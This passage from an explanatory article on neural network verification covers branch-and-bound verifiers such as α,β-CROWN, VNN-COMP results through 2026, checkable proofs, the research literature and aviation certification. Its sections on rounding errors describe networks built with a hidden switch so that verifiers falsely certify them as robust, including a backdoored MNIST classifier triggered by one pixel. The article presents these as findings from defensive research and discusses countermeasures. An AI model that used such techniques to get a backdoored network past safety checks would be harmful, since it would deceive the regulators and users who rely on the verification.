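| x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so h1 is on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | proved |
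| h1 on, h2 on | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | proved |

The proof needs three cases, compared with four when we listed every combination of on and off. The method saves no work here, because it had to calculate five limits to get there, but it can on larger networks. If a verifier can prove a case after fixing 10 of 300 ReLUs, it can skip the 2^290 combinations of the others.

The number of cases can still double with every level of splitting. Tighter bounds end the splitting earlier, and a good choice of which ReLU to split can do the same.

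### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021. Huan Zhang, who led the work on CROWN in 2018, develops it with a team that now has its base at the University of Illinois. The two Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that the program adjusts to tighten CROWN's bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lines below the ReLUs. CROWN picks them by a fixed rule, while α,β-CROWN searches for slopes that give a tighter limit. In the example network, it could start from slopes of 1/2, which put the lower limit on y at −1, and reduce them to 0, which gives the exact limit of 0. The program adjusts the slopes for all the neurons at once in small steps, much as training adjusts weights. It can stop at any time, because every step gives a valid limit.

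The β values make use of the conditions that come from splitting. In the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 equals x1 + x2, and h2 is at least 0, so y ≥ x1 + x2. Over the whole square, this can be as low as −2. That limit is poor because the calculation has forgotten that x1 + x2 is not negative in this case. Subtracting β times x1 + x2, where β is at least 0, can only lower the right-hand side, so the limit remains valid:

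y ≥ (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

With β = 1, the limit rises from −2 to 0. A linear program would account for the condition automatically, but solving one for each of thousands of cases is slow. With β, the verifier needs only a few more passes through the network.

Later versions also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for the real network but not for the whole over-approximation. In the example, the cutting plane h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would prove the property without any splitting. In 2025 the team added a method that discards the parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. The team reported that this more than halved the total running time for one group of control problems.

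These calculations mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very quickly, and the program can handle many cases in one batch. Every team used ordinary processors in 2020. By 2022 the top three all used graphics processors and branch and bound, and in 2026, 10 of the 13 verifiers ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

### What the size of the networks means

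The competition has grown since 2020, though not steadily. Only seven teams took part in 2023, fewer than in the first year (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023).

| Year | Teams | Benchmarks | Weights in the largest network | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 0.86 million | none |
| 2021 | 12 | 8, plus 1 unscored | 42 million, mostly zeros | α,β-CROWN |
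| 2022 | 11 | 12, plus 1 unscored | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2023 | 7 | 10, plus 4 unscored | – | α,β-CROWN |
| 2024 | – | – | – | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | 8, of which 1 withdrew | 16 regular, 9 extended | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 11, with 13 verifiers | 24 regular, 6 extended | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |

Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and into the extended track otherwise.

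The largest network grew 160-fold in two years, but that figure alone doesn't measure how much verifiers improved. A problem's difficulty also depends heavily on the input region, because a ReLU that cannot switch between active and inactive within that region never needs splitting.

VGGNet16, the network with 138 million weights, takes colour photographs with 150,528 values. Some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes across the whole image. If only one value can vary, the possible inputs form a short line, and most neurons will probably stay on or stay off along it. A proof for that line gives very little information about other images close to the photograph. Brix and colleagues listed large networks with many changing inputs among the unsolved challenges, partly because the calculations need so much memory.

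The next largest networks in 2026 also had few inputs that could vary. One benchmark's networks had up to 68 million weights and five inputs, and another's had up to 67 million weights and two inputs. Brix and colleagues note that even a relatively small network may be intractable to verify if its training did little to keep its behaviour regular. The record of 138 million weights therefore shows that verifiers can load and process a network of that size, but not that they can prove useful robustness properties of it.

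### The 2026 competition

The seventh competition, in July 2026, had 3,373 problems in the regular track. With 24 benchmarks, the highest possible score was 2,400. These are the results for the top seven verifiers and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
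| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. It also had the best result on all six benchmarks of the extended track, with 600 points to vibecheck's 574 and PyRAT's 478.

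SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It runs a standard attack, then tries CROWN and the α adjustment, and stops without an answer if these fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of the gap comes from its weaker hardware and from network types it could not handle, but the comparison suggests that standard attacks find most of the known counterexamples and more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

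The surprise entry, vibecheck, finished only 65.4 points behind the winner in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that people describe what they want and an AI model writes the program. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

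Most of vibecheck's methods were already known. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the developers list bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and slope adjustment in the style of α-CROWN. The developers call only one part, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, "maybe new". The result is therefore better evidence that AI can build a strong verifier from published ideas than that AI can invent a better method.

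Wehbe and Bak also had advantages that a newcomer would lack. Bak has entered a verifier called nnenum since 2020, helps run the competition and proposed or co-proposed three of the 2026 benchmarks. The competition's format probably helped too. Its thousands of public problems, the available code of several earlier winners and the automatic score make it easy for an AI model to test a change and try again.

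Still, vibecheck was developed remarkably quickly. By comparison, nnenum came 11th in 2026 with 489.3 points after six years of development, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks. If two experts can nearly match the leading verifier in two months, writing the software is no longer much of an obstacle to entering the field. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from vibecheck, but this is weaker evidence of correctness than checking its proofs.

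### What the competition rewards

The rules allow teams to tune their programs for each benchmark. Many of the best verifiers contain several methods with many settings, and choosing the right ones can make a large difference. The developers of MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, selected its methods by hand for each benchmark or type of network. An engineer with a new network has no specialist to do this, and may get much worse results than the competing teams did. However, NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026 without any tuning, according to its developers.

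The scoring also favours verifiers that can enter more benchmarks. In 2026, Bright entered 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 points on them, while NNV entered 19 and averaged about 60. NNV finished two places higher, even though Bright solved more problems. FastBATLLNN is an extreme case because its fast method works on only one kind of network. In 2022 it could earn at most 100 of the 1,200 available points, and it came ninth. For somebody who wants to verify one particular type of network, the results on the relevant benchmark are more useful than the overall ranking.

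Brix and colleagues defend the rule because it encourages developers to write programs that work on new problems. But they suspect it also discourages new teams, who must support many kinds of network before they can compete. In 2022, 18 verifiers registered but only 11 took part. AI coding tools may make it easier for new teams to enter, since much of the work is routine programming.

Participants can also influence which problems count. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, sometimes with outside collaborators. For several of these, it removed the problems that basic CROWN could already solve, which made the benchmarks harder for everyone. But a team will naturally propose the kinds of network its own program can handle. The vote limits this advantage, although the voters are also competitors.

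The time limits also differ from those in ordinary use. The problems in a benchmark normally share a total of six hours, so safeNLP allows only 20 seconds for each. A verifier that needs a day for a difficult proof gets no points, although a day may be acceptable for an aircraft system. Verifiers also start from scratch on every problem, while an engineer would usually check many properties of the same network and could reuse earlier calculations. An answer of "unknown" carries no penalty, so there is no reason to stop early on a hopeless problem.

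Progress from one year to the next is also hard to measure. A verifier's score depends on how well the others did, so α,β-CROWN's 2,344 points cannot be compared with its total from an earlier year with different benchmarks and rivals. The organisers kept one benchmark from 2020 for two more years as an unscored extra, but verifiers soon solved nearly all of it. Running old verifiers on new problems doesn't help much either, because their developers had tuned them for the old problems.

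A better comparison should now be possible. Judging by their names, 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 date from 2022 to 2024, and the three available types of machine were already in use in 2022. Better results on an unchanged benchmark, with the same machine and time limit, would have to come from better software or better tuning. Ladner and colleagues still list scored benchmarks for tracking progress as an idea for future competitions.

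## Verifiers that gave wrong answers, and the move to checkable proofs

A verifier can use a sound method and still return a wrong answer. The proofs that Reluplex or CROWN are sound assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Verifiers also have bugs, as other large programs do.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits of every number. It can store 1,000, but it rounds 1,001 to 1,000. The result of adding 1,000, −1,000 and 1 then depends on the order:

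(1,000 − 1,000) + 1 = 1

(1,000 + 1) − 1,000 = 0

Real computers keep about 7 digits in 32-bit format and about 16 in 64-bit format, so it takes more extreme numbers to produce an error this bad. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20, which comes to zero in 64-bit format if the computer adds from left to right.

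A neuron adds up many products, and its weights don't determine the order. Software libraries use whichever order is fastest on the machine. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the sum. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different computers, and possibly none of them match the exact function that the verifier's proof is about. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so even its conclusion about the exact function can be false.

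### Searching for errors at the edge of a proof

Other researchers had already noticed that Reluplex and MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Vincent Tjeng and his colleagues, occasionally gave wrong results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to produce such errors systematically. They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and attacked MIPVerify's robustness proofs in three steps:

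1. Take an image that MIPVerify has proved robust and dim it until the proof only just succeeds. If the image were darker by another ten-millionth, the proof would fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong decision.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, up to 1,000 times over, and keep those that bring the network closer still.

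If the network's decision changes, the result is a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify has "proved". Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five ways of running the network's convolutional layers:

| How the computer ran the network | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
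| graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| graphics processor, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of those successes, 32 used the Winograd method, which saves time but produces larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard had moved every image to the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so this success rate does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images, but its looser bounds kept it from proving robustness for any of the dimmed ones, so there were no false proofs to exploit. To mislead CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network of their own. They chose its weights so that one neuron was always just barely off in exact arithmetic and rounding could turn it on. They found counterexamples for all five ways of running the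 network.

Jia and Rinard argue against relying on a safety margin, such as proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and promising it only for 0.09999. They point out that nobody has shown how large the margin must be, and that whoever supplies the network can make the rounding errors bigger.

### A network with a hidden switch

Zombori and colleagues made the errors as large as they liked. Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1 and uses a huge number ω, such as 10^17:

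A = ReLU(x − 0.5)

B = ReLU(1 − 3A)

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0, B is 1 and C is ω − ω + 1 = 1. If x is even slightly above 0.5, ωB falls far below ω and C is 0. C therefore switches the network between its two classes.

The network adds the 1 last, so it gets the right result. But MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which rearranges the sums. If the solver calculates ω + 1 − ω, it gets 0, and the switch seems to be off for every input. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of ω and the slope of B (−3 above) with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. MIPVerify wrongly reported that every network was robust over the whole input range.

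An inspector would notice a weight of 10^17, so they spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 20 layers, weights of around 6.5 produce a factor of 2^54. MIPVerify gave wrong answers on this version with all three solvers in more than 92% of tests when the factor was 2^54, and in every test when it was larger.

Next they hid the switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network adds one to its answer, so it labels a 3 as a 4. That pixel is always black in MNIST, so ordinary tests don't reveal the change. An attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 0.1 can trigger the switch in every image, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify returned 4.38%, the same figure that Tjeng and colleagues had published for the original network.

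Zombori and colleagues also ran quick, untuned tests on other verifiers. Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 images they tried, though they suspected a separate bug contributed. nnenum wrongly returned "safe" for 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with mixed-integer programming, did so for 33 of 980. ReluVal could not read the altered classifier but gave correct answers for the simple network.

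Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion. This has no measurable effect on the classifier's accuracy, but it destroys the exact cancellation of ω and −ω. In about half of the cases, the switch then stays off permanently. In the others, the switch still works, but MIPVerify can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

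The two papers describe different risks. A company that trains its own network has little reason to worry about Jia and Rinard's errors, which appear only when a property barely holds. A regulator checking other people's networks has more reason to worry, because a supplier may have built the network to pass verification. Running a standard attack alongside the verifier helps only a little. Two such attacks exposed the one-pixel switch on many images, but both missed a version that responds to a pattern of nine pixels.

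### Verifying the calculation that really runs

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up, as DeepZ does. But Jia and Rinard note that the guarantee then covers only certain ways of running the network, and a faster method such as Winograd's needs its own analysis. Another option is to restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough that the computer can round away any error. This requires training a different kind of network, which researchers know less about making robust.

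Verifiers can also check the program code itself. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which Edoardo Manino and colleagues published in 2025, contains 912 such problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. Eight general-purpose software verifiers solved an average of about 11% of them correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3%. These tools account for rounding, but the networks they can handle are still much smaller than those that specialised verifiers can.

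### Tests with known answers

Verifiers also give wrong answers for reasons other than rounding. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "holds" for every problem about a group of vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. No other team found a counterexample, but the answers later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

To expose false proofs of this kind, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks for *SoundnessBench* with counterexamples that only they knew. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points by a very small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if two strong attacks, one of which made 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find it. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every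 property was false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both use a software library that assumed neighbouring patches never overlap, and in these networks they did. The library's developers have since fixed this.
- The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of the 30 counterexamples in three other networks, two of them vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but nobody identified the exact cause.

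PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such mistakes, but neither could read the vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof for any of the 137 counterexamples in plain ReLU networks without pooling. The bugs were in the less common features, which fewer people had used and tested. Agreement between verifiers can also be weak evidence, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library and would have confirmed each other's wrong answers.

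The competition now includes its own version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in the 2025 set had a counterexample, so any answer of "holds" pointed to a bug. The 2026 set also contained properties that verifiers could prove. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track came from this set, which the tool's own team had proposed.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logical formulas as networks, also has known answers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances, while SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results.

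Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier without knowing the correct answer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each value lies within the limits it has calculated. A value outside those limits proves that the verifier has a bug.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one incorrect result in the main track:

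| Verifier | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers include answers of "violated" without a valid counterexample, which probably explains most of Agate's total. Agate, an unfinished program, received no credit for any counterexample. It had incorrect results on 661 of the 662 false properties in the safeNLP benchmark, which suggests that it recognised them as false but didn't provide usable counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 incorrect results on the same benchmark. Those 86 and the 573 counterexamples it did get credit for add up to 659, close to the full 662, so many of the 86 may have the same explanation. A missing counterexample is much less dangerous than a false proof, because it won't lead anyone to rely on a network.

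The count also leaves out undetected false proofs. In 2026, ACT returned "holds" for all 200 problems in the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN did so for only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but Marabou's unsound result of 2023 looked the same, and without known answers or proofs the organisers cannot tell whether ACT's results are sound.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The property y ≤ 2, for instance, is true for the example network because the maximum of y is exactly 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a verifier could submit the point (1.00005, 0), where y = 2.0001. That point lies outside the permitted square, but the organisers would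 have had to accept it, along with another verifier's correct proof that no counterexample exists.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of one program and check the output. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample, the result counts in full and can be used to show that another verifier's proof was false. If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but no other verifier loses points. For example, y is exactly 2 at the point (1, 0), so a verifier could earn points for answering "violated" there even though y ≤ 2 is true. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the fixed program also rounds.

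### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but an answer that a property holds used to come with no comparable evidence. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) changed Marabou to also produce a proof, which a much simpler program can check.

The method relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable nonnegative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Suppose that both ReLUs in the example network are on, so that y = 2·x1, and that y is at least 2.5. Then

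2.5 ≤ 2·x1

x1 ≤ 1

Multiplying the first line by 1 and the second by 2, then adding the results, gives 2.5 + 2·x1 ≤ 2·x1 + 2, or 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole proof for this case. Checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions, even if finding them took a long search.

The full proof that y ≤ 2.5 needs one such list for each case:

| h1 | h2 | If y were at least 2.5 | Limits to add, with multipliers | Result |
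|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2.5 ≤ 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| on | off | 2.5 ≤ x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| off | on | 2.5 ≤ x1 − x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| off | off | 2.5 ≤ 0 | none | 2.5 ≤ 0 |

The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility. Isac and colleagues store the cases as a tree in which each branching point splits one ReLU into on and off, and each end point has its own list of multipliers. Marabou can collect the multipliers as it runs, because the simplex method already multiplies equations and adds them. When Marabou uses a ReLU to tighten a limit, that step needs its own short proof.

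On the aircraft networks, writing proofs added an average of 5.7% to the time taken and almost always succeeded. Checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But a proof can be long, because it needs an entry for every case. To prove the first aircraft property, Reluplex split more than 37,000 times per network on average, and a tree of splits has one more end point, or case, than it has splits.

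The first checker was an ordinary C++ program that rounded its calculations, so it could make mistakes too. In 2025, Remi Desmartin and colleagues published a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It calculates with exact numbers, and they proved that it accepts a proof only if the property holds.

An exact checker would expose the false proofs that Zombori and colleagues obtained, because the multipliers would not produce a contradiction. It would not stop Jia and Rinard's attack, in which the error can come from the network's own rounding. It would catch bugs like the one in the pooling library only if it derived the constraints from the network file instead of taking them from the verifier.

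Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for answers of "holds" as a longer-term goal for the competition. They don't explain the delay, but the technology is probably the main obstacle. Isac and colleagues designed their method for simplex-based verifiers and piecewise-linear activation functions, whereas the competition's leading verifiers use bound propagation on graphics processors and also handle smooth functions. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a proof-producing verifier doesn't help to test the many other verifiers. Requiring proofs now would probably exclude most entrants. That may change, since NeuralSAT's developers have published their own method for generating and checking proofs.

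## The literature since 2017: how many papers, by whom, and who uses them

Researchers have probably published hundreds of papers on neural network verification since 2017, as is often reported, but the published counts aren't enough to confirm this. Some include many papers on other topics, and others omit most of the machine learning community's papers.

### What the reviews counted

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* covers 202 papers, most published after 2017. Its four topics are verification, testing, adversarial attacks and defences, and interpretability, the study of how networks reach their decisions. If the papers were divided equally among these topics, about 50 would concern verification.

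Other researchers have done systematic reviews, which fix the search terms and selection rules in advance. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2020) retrieved 950 papers from six digital libraries, followed references to find more, and selected 83. They were looking for ways to check networks that control machines such as cars and medical devices. Their selection also includes work on testing and interpretability.

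For their February 2026 review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa started with 916 papers and kept 46. A paper had to match all five groups of search terms, including "testing" or "traditional verification", and "safety-critical" or a similar phrase. For one publisher, Springer, an extra condition on the title cut the results from 705 to 135. They also excluded papers on cybersecurity but included papers on programs that monitor a network while it runs or overrule its unsafe actions, although these programs prove nothing about the network itself.

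The narrowest review is *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025). It compares 12 works that use model checking, the exhaustive search through a system's states. One of them, from 2022, turns a network into a finite automaton, as Kleene did in 1951.

| Review | Publication years | Papers found | Papers kept | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* | 2008–2018 | – | 202 | verification, testing, attacks, interpretability |
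| Zhang and Li | 2011–2018 | 950 | 83 | testing and verifying control software |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 2020 to June 2025 | 916 | 46 | formal methods for safety-critical machine learning |
| *Model checking deep neural networks* | 2019–2023 | – | 12 | model checking only |

Which papers a review finds depends as much on the libraries it searches as on the subject it chooses. Ladner and colleagues list seven methods behind α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier. Six of them appeared at NeurIPS and ICLR, machine learning conferences that publish their own proceedings. Newcomb and Ochoa searched the libraries of IEEE, ACM, Elsevier and Springer, none of which publishes those proceedings. Even a careful review limited to those libraries can therefore miss most of the research behind α,β-CROWN.

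Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder (2025), in *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks*, deliberately made a similar restriction, covering ten years of well-known formal verification conferences to describe the subject from that community's point of view. Their data package, *Reproduction Package for Submission `A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction'* (2024), lists every paper at those conferences, the ones that matched their keywords, and the reason for each later exclusion, so other researchers can disagree with a decision and count again.

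None of these reviews covers both kinds of conference under one narrow definition of verification, as a proper count would. The bibliography of the 2026 competition report alone has more than 140 entries. Some describe data sets or general software, but the competition draws on only part of the field, so a total in the hundreds is plausible.

The evidence on growth is mixed. *Model checking deep neural networks* describes a dramatic increase in verification studies in recent years, but Newcomb and Ochoa found a fairly steady number of papers each year, with the fewest in 2020 and the most in 2023. Their sample averages only about eight papers a year, so a handful more could change the trend.

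Machine learning research as a whole has grown, with NeurIPS accepting about 680 papers in 2017, about 1,900 in 2020 and 5,290 in 2025. If the number of verification papers stayed steady from 2020, their share of machine learning research fell by more than half in five years. Meanwhile, much of the interest in attacks has moved to language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacking them and more than 200 on defending them between 2023 and 2025.

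### Two communities

Verification papers come from two groups of researchers with different training. Formal methods researchers, such as the developers of Reluplex, publish at conferences like Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Machine learning researchers, such as Wong and Kolter, publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They often study the same calculation under different names:

| Formal methods | Machine learning |
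|---|---|
| over-approximation | relaxation |
| interval analysis | interval bound propagation |
| counterexample | adversarial example |
| verified | certified |
| input condition | threat model |

The word "transformer" is especially confusing. In abstract interpretation, it means a rule for carrying a set of values through one operation, while in machine learning it means the type of network behind today's language models.

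The two groups also expect different evidence. A formal methods paper usually has to prove that its verifier is sound, and many conferences ask reviewers to run the program. Machine learning reviewers look mainly for better results on standard data sets, such as higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Many accept a certificate that holds with 99.9% confidence, as in randomised smoothing. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* tries to accommodate both views by grading guarantees from strongest to weakest: a definite yes or no, bounds that may improve over time, and statistical limits on the error.

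These habits cause problems for an engineer who wants to train a network for a property and then verify it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe training and verification as two parallel processes with few reliable connections. A team may train for one definition of robustness and verify another.

Cordeiro and colleagues would like engineers to write a property once, in a language that software can translate for both training and verification. Two prototypes do part of this. CAISAR lets a user state a property of several networks and send it to different verifiers. Vehicle can express robustness for a whole image collection in a few lines. It can also pass a proved property to the proof tool Agda as one step in a proof about a larger system, which is useful because a network is usually only one component of a product.

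The groups have become less distinct. α,β-CROWN combines bounds from machine learning with case splitting, a technique familiar to solver developers. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, helped organise a workshop on formal verification at ICML in 2022.

### Workshops, teaching and money

The field's main meeting is the Symposium on AI Verification, which publishes its own proceedings. It grew out of the FoMLAS workshops on formal methods for autonomous systems with machine learning, which began in 2018, and replaced them in 2024. The third symposium took place in Lisbon in July 2026 alongside CAV, and the competition organisers presented their results there.

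Students also got a textbook in 2021, Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. It treats networks as a kind of program, then explains solver-based methods and over-approximations. It assumes little knowledge of neural networks or verification, which helps because few computer science courses teach both.

Most of the people who build verifiers work at universities. The 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition came from institutions in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Australia and India. The only non-university organisation involved was CEA, the French atomic and alternative energies commission, which helped to develop PyRAT. One developer, David Shriver, entered without an affiliation. The competition does not represent the whole field, because it had no verifier from China, while Newcomb and Ochoa found that most of the papers they studied came from the United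 States, Germany and China.

Public money, some of it for defence, has supported much of the work. The British research council EPSRC funded *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* through projects including one on certifying offshore robots. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British defence ministry, also contributed, and one of the survey's authors worked there. Ladner and colleagues report that renting computers for the competition has become expensive as more verifiers are run on more problems, so the organisers have published their evaluation software for teams to use on their own machines.

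### Applications and a commercial tool

Researchers have tried verification on many kinds of network, but companies that depend on it are much harder to find. Newcomb and Ochoa list limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe uses of NNV, the verifier from Vanderbilt University, in malware detection, electricity networks, lung X-rays and credit decisions. For credit, the verifier checks whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's sex, could change the result. It reports the share of applicants for whom it has proved that this cannot happen. For the X-rays, an exact analysis would take too long, so the verifier uses samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

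NNV3 can also vary the weights instead of the inputs. This is useful for small devices, which store weights with fewer digits to save memory. Rounding to eight bits can change a weight by up to about 0.2% of the range of weights in its layer. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their correct label under changes of that size in one layer of a digit classifier. An earlier method proved this for 13. For the other 31 images, NNV3's over-approximation was too loose to give an answer.

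Tumlin and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations of feasibility. The experiments don't show that a bank or a hospital relies on the results. But at least one commercial product exists, the AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB. MathWorks presumably expects engineers to use it, but we can't infer how many do from the fact that it exists.

### Collins Aerospace and the European regulator

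The best-documented industrial case is in aircraft maintenance. Collins Aerospace, a large supplier of aircraft systems, worked with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, on a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. They published their findings in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA).

Airlines replace many parts on a fixed schedule, even if the parts are still in good condition. A reliable estimate of a part's remaining life would let them wait until it is worn, but an overly optimistic estimate could leave a failing part in service.

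The network takes a series of measurements over time, including signs of wear from vibration sensors, and returns a single number. It has no classes, so the relevant form of robustness is the one that limits how far the output may move. Let c be a recorded set of measurements and x a nearby one. Stability then means

if |x_i − c_i| ≤ δ_i for every input i, then |N(x) − N(c)| ≤ ε

where δ_i is the permitted change in input i and ε the permitted change in the estimate. A second property, monotonicity, expresses the fact that worn bearings don't repair themselves:

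if x shows at least as much wear as c and is otherwise the same, then N(x) ≤ N(c)

In general, monotonicity compares two runs of the network, which most verifiers could not handle in 2022. Fixing one input at a recorded measurement c avoids the difficulty. If the network predicts 120 hours for c, the verifier only has to prove that N(x) stays at or below 120 for every x with more wear, within some limit. This is an ordinary property of one network, but the proof covers only inputs near c.

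Collins put three such networks into the 2022 competition. According to the report by Müller and colleagues, the stability problems let 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, while the monotonicity problems used shifts of 5% to 20%. A third group of problems required the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs were in certain ranges.

EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods could provide evidence for some of EASA's requirements, especially the stability of a trained network. They presented the methods as an addition to testing and discussed limits such as poor scaling. EASA did not approve a product on the basis of the study.

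A network that always predicts 120 hours would pass both checks, just as one that labels every image "cat" is robust, so engineers still have to measure accuracy on real bearings. Unlike those measurements, the proofs guarantee that no small sensor error in the tested regions will cause a large jump in the estimate.

### Aviation standards

Since 2011, a supplement to DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, has let developers of ordinary software use formal proofs in place of some tests. The obstacle for neural networks is that the standard also expects developers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for an individual weight.

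EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which means collecting evidence about the data, the training process and the trained network. It published its first guidance in 2021, for systems that assist people, and extended it in March 2024 to systems that work with people as a team. In November 2025 it formally proposed detailed specifications. The FAA, the American regulator, published a roadmap in 2024 in which it favours starting with low-risk uses. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE began work in 2019 on a development standard known as ED-324 or ARP6983.

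At the start of 2026, European aviation therefore had guidance and a proposal, but no final rules. Companies can plan their evidence around these documents but cannot yet be sure that a given set of proofs will be enough.

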